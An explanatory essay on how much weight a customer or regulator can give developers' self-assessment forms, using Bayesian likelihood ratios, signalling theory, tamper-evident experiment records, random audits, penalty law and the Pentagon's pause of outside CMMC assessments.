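A small customer of the hiring-software company may have no money for an auditor, so it has to decide how far to believe the tick beside "we tested for bias". An answer is evidence for a claim if developers give that answer more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

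likelihood ratio = P(answer, if the claim is true) / P(answer, if the claim is false)

Bayes' rule then shows how far the answer should move the customer's belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

If the ratio is 1, the answer leaves the customer's belief unchanged, however official the form looks.

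### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers. A rule requires developers to test for bias, and 60% of them comply. Of those that comply, 98% say "yes" on the form, and the rest say "no" by mistake. Of those that don't comply, 80% also say "yes". Among 1,000 developers, the answers would be as follows.

| | Says yes | Says no | Total |
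|---|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | 588 | 12 | 600 |
| **Does not comply** | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| **Total** | 908 | 92 | 1,000 |

Before the developer answers, the odds of compliance are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.80, or 1.225, which raises the odds to about 1.84 and the probability from 60% to about 65%. A "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1, which lowers the odds to 0.15 and the probability to about 13%.

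The customer learns far more from an admission than from an assurance, because a developer that complies has almost no reason to say that it doesn't. But over 90% of the forms in this example contain a "yes", which barely changes her estimate of whether the developer complies.

If checks and penalties reduced the share of non-compliers who say "yes" from 80% to 30%, the ratio for a "yes" would rise to about 3.3 and the probability of compliance to about 83%. The same 600 developers would comply and give the same answers as before. Their "yes" would be more believable only because fewer non-compliers would also say it, so honest developers can gain from checks on their competitors.

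### Twenty yeses from one team

The company's form may contain twenty questions about its work on bias, all answered "yes". If each answer had a ratio of 1.225 and the answers were independent, the customer could multiply the ratios to get about 58 (1.225²⁰), which would raise the probability of compliance from 60% to almost 99%.

The multiplication assumes that a non-compliant developer decides separately for each question whether to answer falsely. If it did, the chance of twenty false yeses would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, and only about 5 of the 400 non-compliers would answer yes to every question. But one compliance officer probably fills in the whole form. If she believes the product is fine, or wants the contract, that affects all twenty answers.

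Suppose half of the non-compliant developers have a team that ticks everything. At least half of the non-compliers then return a perfect form, so the likelihood ratio of a perfect form can't exceed 1 / 0.5, or 2, however many questions the designer adds. In the extreme case, where every developer gives the same answer to every question, twenty yeses have the same likelihood ratio as a single yes, 1.225. A longer form can still help if different people answer the questions without conferring, or if some questions require things a careless team can't easily supply.

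### Talk and proof

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things. Suppose hiring software can score from 0 to 100 for fairness, and the developer wants the customer to think its product is 10 points fairer than it is. It can't credibly report an exact score, because the customer would subtract 10 points and the developer would then add 10 more.

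In this version of the model, the developer can get across at most two messages, that its score is below 30 or that it is above 30. A customer who hears "below" expects 15 on average, and one who hears "above" expects 65. A developer whose true score is exactly 30 would like the customer to believe 40, which is 25 points from both expectations, so it has no preference between the messages. Developers with lower scores do better saying "below" and those with higher scores do better saying "above", so both messages are believable. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, its statements would tell the customer nothing about the score.

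Most sellers want customers to think as highly of the product as possible, whatever its quality, so in theory their unsupported claims should be worthless as evidence. In practice, a ticked box on a self-assessment form is probably worth a little more, since most people dislike lying and some worry about getting caught.

The result is very different if the seller can prove what it says. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who can stay silent but can't lie. If five vendors' bias tests scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 and all of them stay silent, a customer who knows the range expects 50, so the vendors with 90 and 70 do better to publish. The customer now expects an average of 30 from the silent vendors, so the vendor with 50 publishes. The remaining two average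 20, so the vendor with 30 publishes as well, and the customer can work out the last one's score.

This unravelling depends on results being easy to publish and on customers being suspicious of silence. Customers must also know that each vendor has a result, since a vendor that never ran a test looks the same as one hiding a bad result. They can address this problem by using a form that requires either the report of the latest bias test or a statement that none exists.

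Financial auditors rank evidence in much the same way. ISA 500, the international auditing standard on evidence, treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when the auditor obtained it directly rather than by asking, and when it is written rather than spoken. A company's internal records are more reliable if the company has effective controls over how staff create and keep them. Auditors must also obtain signed statements from management, which are the same kind of evidence as a developer's completed form, but under a companion standard, ISA 580, those statements are not sufficient evidence on their own.

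### Records that a developer can't rewrite

The harder a supporting artefact would be to produce without doing the work, the more weight it adds to a developer's answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of compliant developers can show a dated and detailed test report, but only 10% of non-compliant ones can. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and seeing it raises the customer's estimate that the developer is compliant from 60% to about 93%. If the developer can't produce a report when asked, the estimate drops to about 14%, almost as low as if it had answered "no". Both effects shrink if non-compliant developers learn to write convincing reports.

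In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) propose a way to make such records harder to fake. They point out that a researcher who invented every result can still tick every box on a conference's checklist. Sharing the code doesn't fully solve the problem, because code that can produce results may not have produced the ones in the paper.

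In their scheme, researchers start an experiment through a small program that records what the experiment prints, which code it used and how hard the processor worked. The program then condenses the record into a 64-character fingerprint, which changes if even one character of the record changes. An outside service receives only the fingerprint and signs it with a key that the researchers never hold. Anyone can later check the record against the signature, while the data stay with the researchers. Changing a 71 to a 91 afterwards would require forging the signature or finding a second record with the same fingerprint, and both are practically impossible.

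The scheme's most useful feature for the hiring-software company may be that it counts test runs. If the company ran five bias tests and published only the best, the signed record would list all five, including any that failed or were interrupted. But the company could still run the other four without the program, and the record would not show them.

Keita and Homan acknowledge other gaps. Someone who controls the computer's operating system can give the program false readings, and a thief who steals the signing key can sign anything. The signature also doesn't show whether the experiment was any good. A bias test that compared men with women and old with young, but never looked at older women, would still get a valid signature. Keita and Homan also built the software they recommend, K-Veritas, though they would accept any tool with the same security properties. They expect conferences would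 need three to eight years from first adoption before they could require such records.

They extend the idea to AI agents. Instructing an agent to log its own actions doesn't meet their standard, because a fault or a dishonest operator could cause it to skip an entry. Their design blocks each action that needs a record until the entry exists. A common question on developers' forms is whether the system keeps an audit trail, and a developer with either arrangement could truthfully answer "yes".

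### Checks and signatures

A customer or regulator can test a self-assessment by checking a random sample of its answers. If 4 of the 20 "yes" answers on a form are false, a checker who examines 5 of them at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one false answer. The developer can't tell in advance which five it will have to prove, so it has to be ready to support all 20.

Random checks also let a regulator estimate the share of yeses that are false, a figure that was invented for the worked example. If a regulator drew 50 yeses at random from all the forms it received and found 10 of them false, it would estimate that about 20% of all yeses were false, give or take 11 percentage points.

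A named signatory adds weight to a self-assessment if she has something to lose. At the hiring-software company, a director who must personally vouch for the bias test has a reason to ask for the log first. Signing by itself appears to do little. A well-known 2012 study found that people report more honestly if they sign at the top of a form instead of the bottom, but Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce the result in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, and the journal later retracted the original study. A signature for each item is probably better than one for the whole form, since a director can sign a general declaration without noticing which claims it covers.

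### When lying doesn't pay

A company that cares only about money will avoid a false "yes" if

p × L > G

where G is what it gains from the lie, p is the chance that someone exposes it, and L is everything the company then loses, including fines, repayments and customers. Suppose a false answer about bias testing wins a contract worth $200,000 in profit. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss has to exceed $4 million to make the lie a bad bet. If it is 25%, a loss of more than $800,000 is enough.

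California's Senate Bill 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of a company's frontier models or how the company manages those risks. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For a large developer, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it.

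A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. With a 10% chance of exposure, a single fine would deter only lies worth less than $100,000 to the company, and releasing a new model can be worth far more. The fine alone therefore gives little reason to believe a developer's statement. However, the law also protects employees who report dangers, which should raise the chance of exposure, and the loss of trust would probably hurt a company caught lying about catastrophic risk far more than the fine.

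The EU's AI Act sets a higher maximum fine. Under Article 99, a company can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies), if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a national authority or notified body. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €100 million. But if a provider's declaration of conformity is wrong and no authority follows it up, that fine doesn't apply. The provider can then be fined only for breaching the underlying duties (up to €15 million or 3% of turnover), and only if an authority discovers the breach.

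Defence contractors face a third arrangement under the US False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower who brings the case receives a share of the money recovered. The share raises p as well as L, because any employee who knows the truth has a reason to report it. A whistleblower's lawsuit led to the MORSECORP settlement.

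Heavy penalties can also backfire. If a company can be punished only for what it knew, its lawyers may prefer that nobody test for bias. A question such as "Are you aware of any bias in your system?" rewards this ignorance, but a request for the date and report of the last test doesn't.

### Making it safe to say no

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed how a regulator can get companies to admit violations without making violations more attractive. Suppose inspectors catch 10% of violators and fine them $1 million. A violator who stays quiet pays $100,000 on average. If the regulator charges companies that come forward slightly less than that, confessing is cheaper. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so the penalties deter nearly as many companies, and inspectors no longer have to search for the ones that confessed.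 The theory assumes that companies know about their own violations and calculate in this way, but small developers may not.

For an ordinary self-assessment form to encourage honest answers, a developer must lose less by answering "no" than it would lose on average by falsely answering "yes". A customer who rejects every vendor that admits a gap penalizes honesty as heavily as she can. She would get better answers if she gave vendors a few months to close the gaps they admit. The Pentagon has a similar rule in its self-assessment for contractors with sensitive information. Contractors may list certain unmet requirements in a plan and have 180 days to meet them, according to the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War).

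Some evidence suggests that companies improve after disclosing their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after using the scheme. Regulators had also shifted their inspections away from these companies, and Toffel and Short concluded that the companies had earned the reduced scrutiny.

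These companies chose to come forward, so their disclosure may have been more a sign of good management than a cause of it. That hardly matters to someone reading a self-assessment, who only needs a sign. A more important limitation is that the companies were reporting violations, so the study supports trusting a developer that volunteers its own failures but offers little support for trusting one that reports only successes.

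Self-reporting also seems to work best under close inspection. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that American industrial plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely. Plants with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep those promises. An AI regulator that replaced inspection with self-assessment would therefore weaken one of the conditions that make self-assessment informative. Self-assessment would also probably have the least effect on the developers that most need to reform.

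### What outside checks cost: the Pentagon's reversal

The US Department of Defense recently had to weigh the benefits of outside checks against their cost. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme was going to require many contractors with sensitive information to pass a third-party assessment from 10 November 2026. On 13 July the department suspended that requirement. Contractors still assess themselves, a company official affirms compliance every year, and the government assesses selected companies.

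The department's main reason was the burden on small businesses. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Pentagon estimate that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessor and the rest to preparation, documents and staff time. The Small Business Administration's estimates, which include much more, are up to $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

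A company that avoids the outside assessment saves about a third of the cost, according to the second set of figures. Most of the cost remains because it comes from installing the safeguards rather than proving that they exist. CSIS makes the same criticism of the debate and adds that contractors have been required to have these safeguards since 2017. A company that saves much more than a third through self-assessment may be spending less on the security itself.

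The shortage of assessors was harder to dispute. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying that "the math just simply doesn't math." More than 100,000 companies needed an assessment, and the roughly 100 organisations that could give one had 633 certified assessors in late 2025. With three assessors to a team and certificates that last three years, each team would have had to complete about three assessments a week. GAO, Congress's audit office, had warned in March in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that the department had not fully dealt with the risk of a shortage.

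The same arithmetic supports random checks. If the teams assessed 5% of the companies each year, each team would have about 24 assessments to do, which looks feasible. Contractors would then face a real chance of exposure, at a small fraction of the cost of assessing every company. The government-led assessments that the department has kept could work this way, but only if it chooses some companies at random and assesses enough of them for contractors to notice.

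The department's request for comments asked contractors whether self-assessments improve their security or whether they do them only to comply, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. Davies said in September that over half of the more than 1,100 responses received had supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She also conceded that the department had not yet decided how to prove that contractors follow the rules. Contractors had an obvious interest in supporting the pause, while The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, had an interest in opposing it and told the department that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification".

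By October, the department's task force had set out options. Those listed in Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, from reporting by Federal News Network, include more consistent guidance for assessors, better labelling of sensitive information, credit for work that companies have already done under other security standards, and a possible restart of outside assessments on a narrower scale. The department had approved none of them by the end of that month. The comments weaken the argument that outside assessors were the problem, because many respondents complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. A contractor that assesses itself has all of these problems too.

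In its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal*, PreVeil, which sells security software to contractors, suggests a compromise for small businesses. A company would assess itself but upload specified evidence, and a named executive would sign for each item. AI would then evaluate the submissions, and human assessors would examine a sample. PreVeil would benefit if compliance became cheaper, and language models can judge paperwork too generously, as some did in Marino and colleagues' tests. But the uploaded evidence, personal responsibility and sampling each make a false "yes" harder or riskier to give. For a small AI developer, something similar would probably be more realistic than a full audit.

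### When a self-assessment is enough

Whether a customer should pay for more than the form depends on how much a wrong answer would cost her. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that noncompliant hiring software would cost her $50,000 in complaints and replacement, and that a $10,000 outside test would always reveal the problem in time. After a bare "yes" there is still a 35% chance that the developer did not comply, so her expected loss is $17,500 and the test is worth buying. If checks and penalties have made the "yes" more trustworthy, the chance is 17% and the expected loss is $8,500, which is less than the price of the test, so she can reasonably rely on the form.

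If the software unfairly rejects a thousand applicants, they bear most of the harm, so a customer who counts only her own losses will buy too few tests. This is a reason for a regulator, rather than buyers, to decide which systems need an outside check.

Self-assessment alone is easiest to defend when a wrong answer would do little damage, the question is precise and the answer is easy to check. "Is your system in the EU database?" meets all three conditions, and almost no developer would lie about it. The Pentagon's programme followed the same logic before the suspension. Contractors with only basic contract information assessed themselves against 15 requirements, while outside assessments were planned for many of those with more sensitive material.

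Self-assessment is also adequate evidence, whatever the stakes, when a developer admits a problem. If a developer reports that its model has crossed a danger threshold, outsiders have enough reason to ask for stronger safeguards without waiting for an auditor to confirm it.

A favourable self-assessment is not enough by itself if the harm could be severe or irreversible, if the question calls for a judgement such as whether a risk is acceptable, or if nobody outside the company could discover a mistake. A statement that a frontier model can't help build a biological weapon meets all three conditions. Fines do little to help, because a fine will hardly matter by the time events prove the statement wrong.

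Better incentives also can't make a question more relevant. As Davies writes, "compliance doesn't equal security". Even if no developer gave a false "yes" to "Did you test for bias?", the customer would still need the test report to see the results.
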